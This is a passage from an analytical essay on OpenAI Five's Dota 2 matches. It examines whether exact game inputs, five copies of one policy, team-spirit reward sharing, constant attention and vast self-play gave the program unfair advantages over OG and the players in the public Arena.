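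Exact knowledge of the present was probably not enough to time last hits well. A creep loses health in jumps as other units hit it, and the attacker's blow takes time to land, so the attacker has to predict the creep's health a moment ahead. OpenAI Five could choose the exact frame for an action, which should have helped with timing, but it did not learn to use this option. A lack of incentive is a less likely explanation. In the reward scheme that Berner and colleagues describe, a last hit earned about 0.4 points in total, which is substantial given that a death subtracted 1 point and a hero can get many last hits in the first few minutes.

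This evidence is limited to one commentator's impression of an early version. OpenAI did not publish a similar rating for the program that beat OG, which had a much larger network and far more training. Still, the evidence shows that exact game data did not automatically give the early version a skill that seems to depend on such data.

According to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros*, OpenAI Five sometimes cast powerful spells when few or no enemies were nearby in its match against paiN Gaming at The International. It wasted these spells even though it had the exact positions of all visible enemies.

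### Orders without a cursor

OpenAI Five's orders were structured, like its inputs. At each timestep, the network chose one primary action, such as moving, attacking, casting a particular spell or using an item. Simple filters had already removed most impossible actions, such as casting a spell that was on cooldown. In the games against OG, this left an average of 8.1 primary actions. If the action needed a target, the network picked one of the 189 units on its list, and if it needed a location, the network picked a point near its own hero or the chosen unit.

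OpenAI Five selected targets without moving a cursor, so it could not misclick. In a crowded fight, a person trying to stun the enemy's best hero may click on a creep standing in front of it. If they miss both, an attack order can become an order to walk to that spot. The network could select a hero as easily in a crowd as in an empty field. It could still choose an invalid target, but then the game did nothing and the program lost one timestep.

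OpenAI Five's control was error-free only in carrying out orders. The network could still make bad choices. The program also drew each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it occasionally took an action to which the network had assigned a low probability.

Fixed rules handled buying items, steering the courier and deciding which items a hero kept ready for use, all of which take a human player clicks and attention. The rules made the program rigid, since it followed a set shopping list for each hero, but shopping never interrupted its control of a fight. OpenAI also trained a version in which the model controlled item swaps. According to suchenzang in nadipity's thread, that version swapped items no better than the fixed rule, and the team went back to the rule before the match with OG.

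Human players had finer control over where they aimed. They could click anywhere on the ground, while OpenAI Five could aim only at the 81 points of a 9-by-9 grid. If the points are evenly spaced, they lie in 48 directions from the center, and neighboring directions are up to 14 degrees apart. This made little difference for walking, because the program could correct its course at the next timestep. For some spells, it could also center the grid on an enemy to hit that enemy exactly. The grid limited the program more when the best place for a spell was between several units.

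In August 2018, OpenAI reported that the network had at first used the same output to select grid positions for walking and for placing wards. It often dropped wards in the direction it seemed to be walking, presumably because movement orders are much more common and had shaped what that output learned. The engineers split the output into two copies that could learn separately.

### What the inputs left out

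OpenAI had to encode each feature of the game before the network could receive it, and sometimes left out things that any human player sees at once. Until shortly before June 2018, for example, the inputs did not include the area affected by Shrapnel, a spell that makes projectiles rain down for several seconds. OpenAI observed that the program learned to walk out of the area, because its inputs showed its health falling, but did not learn to avoid walking in.

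The problem apparently lasted into the Arena, when a commenter in nadipity's thread wrote that the program still could not tell where Shrapnel was, and suchenzang agreed that the inputs covered only part of what was available. But the final list of inputs includes spells affecting the ground near the hero, and OpenAI had improved those inputs in January 2019. The program that played OG therefore probably received rough information about these areas, though perhaps not for every spell.

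Other gaps in the program's inputs affected how it played. nadipity recalled that the team took a long time to realize that the program never attacked the hero Gyrocopter's homing missile because it couldn't see the missile. At first the engineers also didn't give the program data on all the trees on the map, which is partly why they stopped it from buying tangoes, a cheap item that heals a hero who eats a tree. Timers for the arrival of runes and neutral creeps, which a player can work out from the game clock, became inputs only in October 2018.

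Earthshaker shows both kinds of weakness. His spell Fissure raises a long, narrow ridge that stuns enemies and blocks their path for a few seconds. The best place for the ridge is often behind an enemy or between two of them, which is difficult to target with a coarse grid. The commenter who mentioned Shrapnel said the program could not observe the ridge either, and detected it only when a hero failed to move as expected. Berner and colleagues say only that the program had trouble with the geometry of Fissure and did worse with Earthshaker in training.

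These advantages also affected how OpenAI Five rated its opponents. When OG chose Earthshaker first in game one, OpenAI Five's estimate of its own chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. The estimate came from games it had played against itself, so it was a poor guide to how well OG could play the hero.

### The ban on controlling several units

The interface would have mattered more if players could have commanded several units at once. Dota has items that create copies of a hero, summon fighters or take over a creep, and a skilled player can give each of these units separate orders. A person has to select one unit after another, but a program could direct them all at once. OpenAI Five and its opponents, including OG, played without four sources of these extra units: the Illusion Rune, Manta Style, Helm of the Dominator and Necronomicon.

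Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI removed the items to avoid the technical complexity of letting the program control several units. But The Game Haus reports that the developers said in a panel discussion before the Finals that they removed them because the program would have had an unfair advantage. The article says that difficulty was not the reason.

The technical reason has better support. In July 2018, OpenAI listed summoned units and illusions among the last parts of the game it had not yet integrated, and did not mention fairness. According to nadipity, the team also excluded heroes who rely on summoned units or illusions when it trained a pool of about 80 heroes as an experiment, where fairness to people was not an issue. The design of the outputs also fits this explanation, because the network could choose the target of an order but not which unit should carry it out.

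The developers may well have made the remark about fairness, and the point is sensible. The engineers could also see, once they had decided not to add the feature, that it would have drawn complaints. But the report of the panel is second-hand, and the ban is weak evidence that OpenAI limited the program to be fair.

### Whether the interface biased the comparison

Berner and colleagues acknowledge differences between the program's inputs and a human's view, but "do not believe they introduce significant bias" in games against people. They chose this design because they wanted to study planning and decisions rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have taken many times more computing power. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that drawing the frames would require thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. These are good reasons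 for using the interface, but they do not show that its effect was small.

Critics argue that a program can win by executing ordinary plans more precisely than people can. A player in nadipity's thread compared this precision to an aimbot, a cheat that aims automatically in shooting games. He thought OpenAI Five was too good at attacking and casting spells in team fights, and saw no sign that it understood the bigger picture. PC Gamer highlights a similar opinion from the Benchmark, that beating the program mechanically was "not possible" and people would have to surprise it instead.

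OpenAI Five appears to have used strategy. By June 2018, it regularly gave up its own safest lane to take control of the enemy's, a tactic that professionals had adopted only in the previous few years. Blitz told OpenAI that he had played for eight years before a professional team explained it to him. Access to exact health values doesn't explain why the program chose this tactic, but it could have made the tactic easier to carry out, since the tactic leads to fights in which small differences decide who dies.

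Another reply in the thread was that the program's precision did not matter, because OpenAI wanted to find out what its training method could learn. The interface is a minor issue for that purpose, but OpenAI also presented the match as a test against the world champions, so it matters whether the champions played with a handicap.

OpenAI Five already received the whole visible game state at once when it lost to professionals in August 2018, so this interface alone was not enough to beat them. The Register blamed the program's loss to paiN Gaming on a lack of long-term strategy. Better play must therefore account for much of the later improvement, though the April 2019 program may still have needed its exact inputs to beat OG.

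OpenAI did not publish an ablation of the interface. A simple version would have compared two copies of the program, one trained with rounded health values and only one screen's worth of detail at a time, and the other with the normal inputs. Each would need its own training, because a network that had always received exact values would play worse with rounded ones for lack of practice. Berner and colleagues ran small training experiments of about a week on other questions, including the number of heroes, so they could have run a test on that scale. It would have covered only the early stages of learning, long before the program was good enough to play professionals.

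## Five copies of one policy: how the team coordinated

Human Dota teammates have to agree on a plan before they can carry it out together. OpenAI Five's heroes mostly did not need to, because the same policy controlled all five and used almost the same information for each. OpenAI and some of its opponents considered teamwork the program's main strength. If they were right, much of that strength may have come from sharing a policy and nearly all information, which no human team can do.

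### One policy, five heroes

The five copies received almost identical observations because each Dota player can see whatever any hero on the team sees. According to Berner and colleagues, the only inputs that differed were the terrain near each copy's hero, that hero's previous action, and some details about each unit, such as its distance from the hero.

The network condensed the data on each unit into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then attached the controlled hero's embedding to its summary of the whole game to identify the hero each replica controlled. The replicas had identical parameters, so only this embedding and the few inputs that depended on the hero could make Lion and Sniper behave differently.

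The replicas had separate memories, but these also formed from nearly the same history. If an enemy disappeared into the fog, every replica had received the enemy's last position. On a human team, one player may notice that an enemy is missing, and the other four may find out only if that player tells them.

Training also kept the replicas' skills and habits the same. The experience of all five heroes went into one set of parameters, so an update that made the policy quicker to join fights could do so for every hero at once. Human teammates have to get used to each other's styles. In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, Jesse Vainikka, who played for OG as JerAx, said his teammate ana had a very personal style, which the other four understood and knew how to support. He doubted that players on another team would fit with ana so easily. A replica never had to learn a teammate's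 style, because in training it played only alongside copies of itself.

### Agreeing without talking

Suppose an attack on a tower only makes sense if all five heroes join, and five human players have no time to discuss it. Each of them recognizes the opportunity with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five join is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. In another 33% of cases exactly four of them go, which may be worse than not attacking at all, since they could meet a full enemy team. Now suppose that five copies look at the same situation and always reach the same conclusion. They are no better at recognizing the opportunity, but all five go 90% of the time and nobody goes in the other 10%.

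The numbers are invented, and real teams talk, which raises their chance of acting together. One drawback of copies is that if their shared judgment is wrong, all five join the bad fight, without a more cautious teammate to call it off.

OpenAI Five did not fully match the ideal case, because each replica drew its own action at random from the policy's probabilities. If every replica gave attacking a probability of 0.9, all five would choose to attack on the same draw only 59% of the time, just as with the human players. But the replicas drew again every 133 milliseconds. The chance that a hero would get no attack order in three draws is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so there is a 99.5% chance that all five would have received at least one after 0.4 seconds, whereas a person who misses an opportunity can easily keep missing it for several seconds.

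A single sampled action matters more when it uses a spell with a long cooldown. Suppose Lion's replica decides to stun an enemy based on the observation at frame 4. The order takes effect on frame 9 at the earliest, so the spell is missing from the observation at frame 8, and the other replicas first see it at frame 12. If one of them stuns the same enemy before then, the team may waste a spell.

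To avoid this, a replica has to predict what its teammates will do. It should be good at this, since its teammates follow the same policy. Training could also have produced a fixed order, such as Lion always stunning first. OpenAI did not publish an analysis of such habits, so it is unclear how many the policy learned.

There is better evidence for agreement on larger plans. OpenAI trained small extra networks to predict, from each replica's memory, whether its hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. This training left the rest of the program unchanged, so the extra networks could only use information already in that memory. Berner and colleagues applied them to the first game against OG. In several cases, the networks predicted that all five heroes would join an attack, and they did. In a few others, the networks predicted that all but one or two heroes would join, and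 the replay shows that the remaining heroes were busy elsewhere on the map.

The predictions also changed when a plan failed. At one point, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower in the bottom lane and their predictions rose. Then OG's heroes chased them away, and the predictions fell back to zero. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. This suggests that the replicas' memories contained a fairly consistent picture of who was going where. However, the evidence comes from one game, and Berner and colleagues do not count how often the predictions were wrong.

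Fixed rules also coordinated some of the team's work. Another extra network predicted each hero's end-of-game rank within the team by total resources collected. The item-buying script used this prediction to choose which hero paid for shared items such as wards, a job that human teams usually give to their poorest heroes.

### Team spirit

Identical parameters do not make a team selfless. Five copies of a greedy policy would compete for the same gold. OpenAI addressed this with the team spirit setting, written τ, which determined how much of its own reward each hero kept:

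r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

Here ρ_i is the reward hero i earned, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and r_i is the final reward the hero received in training. At τ = 0 each hero keeps what it earns, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average.

Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 points, and each of the others receives 0.3. At τ = 1, every hero receives 1 point, and the total remains 5 whatever the value of τ.

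The setting matters most when a hero can help the team at its own expense. Suppose a hero dies, which costs it 1 point, and a teammate earns 2.5 points as a result. The average is 0.3, so the dead hero receives

−(1 − τ) + 0.3τ = −1 + 1.3τ

This is negative unless τ is above about 0.77. At lower settings, training would discourage the sacrifice even though the team gains from it. Every hero received the full reward for winning and for destroying buildings at any setting, so team spirit mainly affected the rewards for things like gold, experience and deaths.

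Sharing everything from the start would slow down learning, because a hero's reward would then depend heavily on what its teammates happened to do. In the formula, a hero's own raw reward has a weight of 1 − τ + τ/5, and each teammate's has a weight of τ/5. If the five raw rewards vary independently and by the same amount, it is possible to calculate how much of the variation in a hero's final reward comes from its teammates:

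| Team spirit | Hero that earned 5 points | Each teammate | Variation that comes from teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because rewards in a real team fight are not independent, but it shows why a beginner learns more easily with a low τ. A hero that has just learned to land a killing blow gets a clear reward for it at τ = 0.3, but at τ = 1 that reward is much harder to separate from the effects of the other four heroes' actions.

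Berner and colleagues tested several team spirit settings in small training runs that each covered about the first week of learning. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a program that acts at random scored 0, their hand-written program scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. A player rated 8.3 points above an opponent wins about 80% of the time. The run with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest up to 125 points, but the run at 0.5 reached 150 and 175 points first.

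This ablation supports starting with a low setting, but it ended while the agents were still far below professional level. Berner and colleagues expected a setting of 1 to be best later on, since it rewards what the team achieves, but did not test this. OpenAI Five's setting rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. The setting for Rerun, the second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the Finals, rose only to 0.8, and Rerun still won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Full sharing was therefore not necessary to play at that level. The two runs differed in many other ways, so this does not show that 0.8 is better than 1.

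Rerun also got worse when its heroes began to use the Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that a hero drops on death and any other hero can pick up. The original OpenAI Five had received the item only after its team spirit had reached 1, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this protected it. They think that passing such a valuable item around makes the rewards vary too much for the network to predict. When team spirit is 1, the reward no longer depends on which teammate ends up with the item.

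In the experiment that rewarded only wins and losses, Berner and colleagues saw that the policy still learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game, though it seemed to play the opening less effectively. All five heroes receive the same reward for a win, so each benefits from helping the others even without points for gold and kills.

### Whether the replicas communicated

In June 2018, OpenAI wrote that the program had no explicit communication channel between the heroes' networks. This surprised Irpan (2018), who had expected the problem to require some communication and had imagined each agent being told which actions the others took at each timestep. He wrote that it was "just five LSTMs each deciding their own actions", with team spirit as the only direct encouragement to work together.

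In the final network, the five replicas shared some information through a "cross-hero pool", which Berner and colleagues describe in an appendix. Each replica turned its observation and its hero's embedding into one long list of numbers. For each entry in the first quarter of the list, the program took the highest value among the five replicas and gave it to all of them. If the replicas had values of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.3 for an entry, each continued with 0.7. The other three quarters stayed separate. Each replica's complete list then went into its LSTM.

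The purpose was to let each replica respond to the few inputs that differed between heroes, one of which was the hero's previous action, including its target. The pool could therefore carry something close to what Irpan had expected. In the example with Lion's stun, Lion's replica chooses the spell after the observation at frame 4. That choice could reach the other replicas through the pool at frame 8, one timestep before they could observe the spell in the game.

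Taking the maximum discards the four lower values for each entry, and a single entry does not identify which teammate produced the highest. The network could have compensated by learning to use certain entries for certain heroes, since each replica's list already reflected the hero it controlled. Berner and colleagues do not report what the entries came to represent.

The pool came before the LSTM, so it could not carry a replica's memory. A human player can tell the team, "I'll be in the top lane in ten seconds." A replica could pass on that it had just ordered its hero to walk north, but its teammates had to infer where the hero was going and when it would arrive. They may often have been able to, since they had the same policy and nearly the same information.

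It is unclear when OpenAI added the pool. The published list of major changes to the program, which starts on 30 June 2018, does not include it, most likely because the pool was there from the start of that training run. The run began five days after the announcement, which described no communication channel, but OpenAI may already have had the pool when it made the announcement and not counted it as communication. If the pool was in place by the end of June, the version that lost to professionals in August 2018 had it, so it cannot explain the later improvement.

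Berner and colleagues did not ablate the inputs that differed between heroes, and they think the program may not have needed them. In that case, the pool probably contributed very little. They do not report an ablation of the pool either. The simplest test would be to train one version with the pool and one without, and have them play each other. The replicas could exchange a little information about the present, but there is no evidence yet of how much they used it.

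### What opponents noticed

Blitz played against an early version in June 2018 and called its teamwork "just overwhelming". OpenAI quoted him at the time as saying it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". He was on a team of strong audience members who had never played together, so almost any organized opponent would have coordinated better than they did. Professional teams are a better comparison.

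JerAx, who lost to OpenAI Five as a member of OG, told LiquidDota that the program was very good at bringing its heroes together and outnumbering its opponents. He said it seemed to take into account which enemies had shown themselves and how long they would need to arrive. He also said it put OG under so much pressure that the players found it hard to tell each other what they wanted to do. OpenAI Five's replicas did not have to talk to each other, so pressure did not make it harder for them to coordinate.

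JerAx also thought the program shared gold better. Human teams usually give most of their gold to a few "core" heroes and leave the supports poor. If everyone has their items before the team groups up, he said, the enemy can't win by shutting down one hero. OpenAI had noticed in June 2018 that the program gave support heroes a larger share than usual. But Berner and colleagues write that it later began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as people do. The final version may have done this to some extent while still giving its supports more than a human team would.

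When JerAx complained that most Dota players don't put the team above themselves, the interviewer asked whether OpenAI did, and he agreed. His agreement is weaker evidence than his other remarks because the question suggested the answer. But his answer fits how OpenAI trained the program, since heroes have no separate rewards at a team spirit of 1.

The program's developers had a similar impression. In nadipity's thread, FakePsyho wrote that a five-hero attack by OpenAI Five was much more frightening than one by people because of the program's "incredible teamfight coordination". He added that the program greatly underestimated how well such attacks would work against human teams. It had only attacked copies of itself, which could defend together as well as it could attack. If he was right, OpenAI Five did not fully use its advantage.

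JerAx thought that OG had made the opposite mistake. He said that when the program grouped up and played confidently, it wasn't worth fighting, but OG sometimes believed they could outplay it. Against a stronger human team, OG would have split up and taken other parts of the map. OpenAI Five's coordination mattered most in large fights, and OG could have avoided some of them.

None of this testimony separates coordination from precise control. The player in nadipity's thread who compared the program to an aimbot also complained that all five heroes focused perfectly on one enemy in a fight. He attributed this to mechanical skill, while FakePsyho would presumably call it coordination. Both can be right, because the heroes must choose the same target and hit it without a misclick.

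Even if OpenAI Five owed its strength more to teamwork than to reflexes, as OpenAI claimed, that teamwork may have been another inhuman advantage, because a human team cannot have five players with the same knowledge, habits and judgment. But some of it was good strategy that people could imitate, such as the way the program shared gold, and JerAx said OpenAI Five had convinced him that there were better ways to play.

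### Playing alongside people

OpenAI Five also played on teams with humans, which gives some idea of how it performed with fewer than four copies of itself as teammates. OpenAI staged a mixed match at the Finals, after the two games against OG (Vazquez, 2019, *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers*). The commentators Sheever and Blitz played against fellow commentators Capitalist and ODPixel. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, three heroes controlled by OpenAI Five completed each team.

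The policy had not been trained to play with human teammates. OpenAI had considered a mixed match at The International in 2018 but assumed this would require special training, and was very surprised at how well the policy worked without it. It still described the program's ability as a teammate as "rudimentary". Testers reported that they felt supported and learned from playing with it. Sheever said that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point" and that it had seemed to trust her to know what she was doing when she didn't.

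Her story has two possible explanations. Training with a high team spirit could have led Viper's replica to die for a teammate. The replica had also only ever played with teammates that made decisions the way it did, so when one of them started a fight, there was usually a good reason. It might follow a human into a hopeless fight because it had never trained with a teammate whose mistakes differed from its own.

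Both sides in the match had two humans and three copies of the program, so the result could not measure how much weaker the program was with human teammates. Many more people tried the cooperative mode during the Arena: WIN.gg counts 18,689 players, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times the number of competitive ones. OpenAI announced a win rate only for the competitive games. During the event, suchenzang wrote in nadipity's thread that the team had not fully researched how the program's behavior differed in cooperative mode.

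Even a win rate would be difficult to interpret. A team with two humans loses two copies of the policy, along with their exact game data and constant reactions. If it did worse than five copies, any of these losses could be the cause. The pool would also have fewer inputs, unless OpenAI kept copies running for the heroes that people controlled.

The mixed games show that the replicas' teamwork did not break down as soon as a teammate who was not a copy joined. This was a real possibility, because agents that train only with copies of themselves can settle on arbitrary habits that work well only within the group. For example, suppose two robots learn to pass each other in a corridor by keeping left, while two others, in a separate training run, learn to keep right. Each pair passes smoothly, but a robot from the first run will collide with one from the second, although both are equally skilled.

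Researchers test for this problem with cross-play, which means putting agents from separate training runs on the same team. OpenAI could have run such a test after it trained Rerun. A team of three heroes controlled by OpenAI Five and two controlled by Rerun would have had the same interface and reaction delay as a normal team, and at least as much individual skill. If it had played clearly worse than five copies of OpenAI Five, the difference would have come mostly from the loss of a shared policy. Berner and colleagues report how often Rerun beat OpenAI Five, but they do not mention any games with both on the same team.

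## Tireless play, practice and unfamiliar opponents

People who call OpenAI Five tireless may mean that it does not wear out over hours of play, that its attention never lapses during a game, that losing a fight does not upset it, or that it practiced far more than a human could in a lifetime. Fatigue can hardly have mattered against OG, since the two games lasted 59 minutes in all. Attention and composure could have mattered even in a series that short, because one bad decision can lose a fight. Practice certainly mattered, but it made the program better at Dota, which is a different kind of advantage from an inhuman interface.

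### Fatigue and attention

paiN Gaming needed 52 minutes for its single win over OpenAI Five in August 2018, almost as long as both of OG's games together. JerAx did not mention tiredness when he explained OG's defeat to LiquidDota. He did complain about the professional season, whose crowded calendar of qualifiers and tournaments was burning players out and keeping them from playing their best. A program does not have that problem, but his complaint was about the professional circuit in general, not about OG's condition on the day of the match.

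If OG had been tiring, the program's advantage should have grown as a game went on. But JerAx thought the program was strongest between the 5th and 15th minutes, and he agreed with N0tail that OG had a good chance if the game was still even after 20. OG's longer game was also the closer one. This doesn't suggest fatigue, though it is weak evidence because close games tend to last longer whatever the cause.

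Constant attention is more likely to have helped. In 59 minutes, each replica received about 26,600 observations and processed every one in the same way. A player who forgets to check the minimap for three seconds misses information that a replica would have received in 22 observations, and an ambush can begin in that time. Such a lapse can happen at any point in a game.

OpenAI Five had blind spots that came from gaps in its inputs or training, so they recurred whenever the same situation did. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the program was slow to protect its ancient during the Arena, so opponents with the right items could destroy the building quickly once they reached it. Opponents can plan around a mistake that a program makes regularly, whereas a distracted human team might make it only once.

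### Composure after a setback

OG lost the first game after N0tail had thought it was won, then lost the second in little more than half the time. One possible explanation for the second loss is "tilt", the players' term for playing worse because of anger or discouragement. LiquidDota's interviewer asked JerAx whether the program had tilted him.

JerAx instead described overthinking. The program did so many things well that when it attacked, he assumed it "must know something that I don't", and only later realized that it sometimes wasn't that smart. He thought OG should have concentrated on their own game. His loss of composure seems to have come more from the opponent's strangeness than from falling behind, so it might have faded with experience.

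OpenAI Five also played differently when it was losing. Berner and colleagues write that it avoided fights and gathered resources, while JerAx thought it became willing to "do more" when behind and played conservatively when ahead. These descriptions partly conflict. In either case, training produced the change because it tended to earn more reward in those positions, whereas a tilted player changes in ways that make losing more likely.

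Human players can also give up. Of OpenAI Five's 15 wins against strong teams between August 2018 and April 2019, seven ended when the humans surrendered, including all four games against SG Esports. Surrendering a private test game may just save time, so it doesn't prove the players were discouraged. Still, a side that always plays on will occasionally win a game that looked lost. Surrendering did not affect the Finals, because OG played both games to the end.

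### The scale of practice

In June 2018, OpenAI Five was playing about 180 years of Dota against itself every day, a rate Engadget still quoted in April 2019. OpenAI later counted about 10,000 years of play by The International in August 2018 and 45,000 by the Finals, an average of 250 years a day. That average fits the roughly 180 days on which the program was training. The average over all 287 days from the start of the run to the Finals would be about 157 years a day.

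OpenAI Five accumulated experience quickly by playing many games at once. Berner and colleagues ran each training game at about half the normal speed because this let them run slightly more than twice as many in parallel. At that speed, completing 250 years of play a day requires roughly 180,000 simultaneous games. A person who played ten hours a day for ten years would accumulate about four years of play, less than one ten-thousandth of the program's total.

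OpenAI Five learned to play well through practice. An untrained copy of the network would have the same precise inputs, reaction delay and stamina, but its heroes would wander aimlessly around the map. People also improve by practicing, and they don't usually consider a professional's ten years of experience an unfair advantage over a beginner. OpenAI could have made the interface fairer by showing OG exact health values, but removing the program's practice would also have removed its skill.

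The figure of 45,000 years also overstates how much the program knew, because it learned little from each game. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of game data two or three times, instead of about once, could halve the speed of learning. Using it eight times might prevent the program from becoming competent. A human team, by contrast, can learn something new each time it watches a recording of the same defeat.

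Reaching OpenAI Five's level also did not require that much practice. Rerun, OpenAI's second agent, became stronger than OpenAI Five while using about a fifth as much computing power to update its network. OpenAI Five had spent much of its training on older versions of the game and with less complete inputs, while Rerun used the final setup from the beginning.

Human professionals also benefit from games they didn't play themselves. According to Berner and colleagues, 500,000 to 1,000,000 people were playing Dota 2 at any one time between 2013 and 2019. With ten players to a game, that is 50,000 to 100,000 years of games per calendar year, minus time spent in menus and waiting for a match. Humans therefore probably played about as much Dota in one year as OpenAI Five did in its whole training run, if not more.

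OG could learn from this experience only indirectly, by copying tactics that other players had discovered. OpenAI Five had no such tactics to copy, since the only human game data in its training helped randomize which items its heroes bought. But everything it learned from its own games went straight into its policy. A large community can produce thousands of lifetimes of play, but no one person can learn directly from all of it.

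### Which side knew the other

OpenAI Five had practiced the restricted game used in the Finals, while OG's experience came mainly from the full game. OpenAI moved the program to the Finals' version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match, but at its average rate, eight days of training amounted to 2,000 years of play.

OG had little chance to get to know OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues' list of major matches includes no earlier games between the two, and the version that played publicly in August 2018 was much weaker. Some of what OG's players had learned about reading human opponents did not apply. For example, humans usually keep their heroes in particular areas of the map and reassign them only occasionally, while OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more often.

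The program had no experience with OG either, since it had never practiced against people. To prepare it for unfamiliar opponents, OpenAI varied the training games by giving the teams random heroes, changing the heroes' starting strength, and adding items to their shopping lists or removing them. This exposed the program to many situations, but its opponents there still made decisions much as it did.

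Both sides therefore faced an unfamiliar opponent, but only OG could learn from the match. In a post-match interview quoted by Irpan, the commentator Purge asked N0tail whether OG would win at least one of five more games. "For sure 1 win," N0tail said. He thought OG would win more often over ten games, and that after 50 they would win "very very reliably". He later added that the program had exploitable flaws in how it played around vision, meaning what each team can see. Irpan took the remark to illustrate the pride people take in learning from very few examples.

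The claim about five games was bold. If "for sure" means a 95% chance and OG's odds were the same in every game, OG would have needed a 45% chance of winning each one. OpenAI Five's twelve straight wins against professional teams do not suggest that its opponents had such good odds. The claim about 50 games is more plausible because it depends on how fast OG would have improved, which two games could not show.

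Earlier series give mixed evidence on how quickly professionals could adapt. Team Secret lost its first game in August 2018 after 17 minutes and then won the next two, which is consistent with rapid learning. But in early 2019, SG Esports lost four games in one day and Alliance lost three. OG did worse in its second game than in its first. The program had become much stronger by then, and three or four games may have been too few to find its weaknesses.

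OpenAI Five could not have adapted to OG even if OpenAI had let it keep learning during the match. Its training updates used batches of about one to three million timesteps, so the 26,600 timesteps from both games would have been 1% to 3% of one batch. The replicas' memories let them respond to events within a game, but lasting changes to the policy took far more data than any human opponent could provide.

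### The Arena as a test

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five to find out whether people could beat it reliably. In 2017, visitors to The International had found several tricks that reliably beat OpenAI's one-on-one bot. Irpan expected somebody to find one that worked against OpenAI Five too.

The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. It lost the other 42 to 29 teams. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, some of them right after the draft, before play began. Without these games, its win rate was 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117). This lower figure probably understates the program's strength a little, since Berner and colleagues say that people often left because they were losing.

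OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its competitive games. Some accounts apply that rate to 42,729 games, but that total, from GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, includes cooperative games, as the article explains. OpenAI's own tally, as Engadget reproduces it, lists 7,257 competitive and 35,466 cooperative games, for a nearly identical total of 42,723.

The Arena did not really test endurance, because the games ran separately and many were played at the same time. If each game lasted 45 minutes, one human team would have needed 227 days without a break to play all the competitive games. Copies of the program could play thousands of opponents at the same standard over a long weekend, which OG could not do, but this did not help the program in a match that lasted an hour.

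The Arena was a better test of how much familiarity with OpenAI Five mattered, although most teams had little time to learn. Teams played an average of 2.3 games, about as many as OG. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate therefore mainly reflects games against people who were new to it, most of whom were also much weaker than OG.

Opponents did have the advantage of all facing the same version of the program. WIN.gg reports that OpenAI had switched off its learning for the event, so players could reuse whatever had worked before. They discussed its weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. Learning during the event would have made little difference, since GamesBeat equates all the Arena play with about 12 minutes of self-play.

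The first defeat came in game 459, after six hours and nine minutes. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and mentions allegations that the team had cheated. After 1,000 games, only three teams had won. If the program's chance of losing had been the same throughout the event, it would have had only a 7% chance of winning its first 458 games. This hints that people got better at beating it, but stronger teams may also have joined later.

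### How teams beat it

One team beat OpenAI Five ten games in a row with the same plan. Its players split up to attack buildings in different lanes and avoided team fights, where the program was strongest. They also killed the program's creeps before they reached the team's base. Buildings in Dota take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program's heroes could not destroy them quickly. The team used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings unseen, and bought items that do extra damage to buildings.

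OG's players recognized part of this plan immediately after the Finals. N0tail told The Register that they "just had to split them up and exploit their flaws", and JerAx had the same idea. In the first game, OG had picked Riki, a hero who fights while invisible, and Berner and colleagues note that people play him very differently from OpenAI Five. OG lost that game despite having some of the right ideas, but the team in the Arena could repeat and refine its plan against an opponent that never changed.

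More self-play might not have removed these weaknesses quickly. Greg Brockman, quoted by ONE Esports, said that further training would not fix the program's scripted parts, but that the program could learn to deal with invisibility. To learn this, it would need to train against opponents that used invisibility well, and in self-play its opponents were copies of itself.

The ten-win team was an exception. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If that figure pools all their games, these teams played about 175 games and lost about 133, so one win usually did not mean that a team could beat the program again.

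The winners were also very good players. According to GamesBeat, the 115 people who beat the program had an average matchmaking rating, the game's measure of individual skill, of 6,500. OpenAI puts a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy trick like those that work against hand-programmed bots. The ten-win streak is consistent with that, because the team's plan was repeatable but probably not easy to carry out.

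The Arena was too short to test N0tail's claim properly. Fifty games of 45 minutes take more than 37 hours, but the most persistent player spent nearly 30 hours there. The streak shows that a skilled team could learn to beat this version of the program repeatedly, which makes his prediction for OG believable. OpenAI retired the program from competition that month, so OG had no chance to play the 50 games.

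## Fair-play rules and handicap tests on other game-playing agents

OpenAI never published a test that removed OpenAI Five's advantages one at a time, but the developers of some other game-playing agents ran such tests. They slowed their agents down or made their aim less accurate, then measured how well the agents played. In a fighting game, agents with human-like delays lost most of their games against a professional. A racing agent with similar delays still drove faster than the best humans. The effect of a handicap seems to depend mostly on the game and on whether the agent can predict what it has to react to.

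### What counts as a fair match

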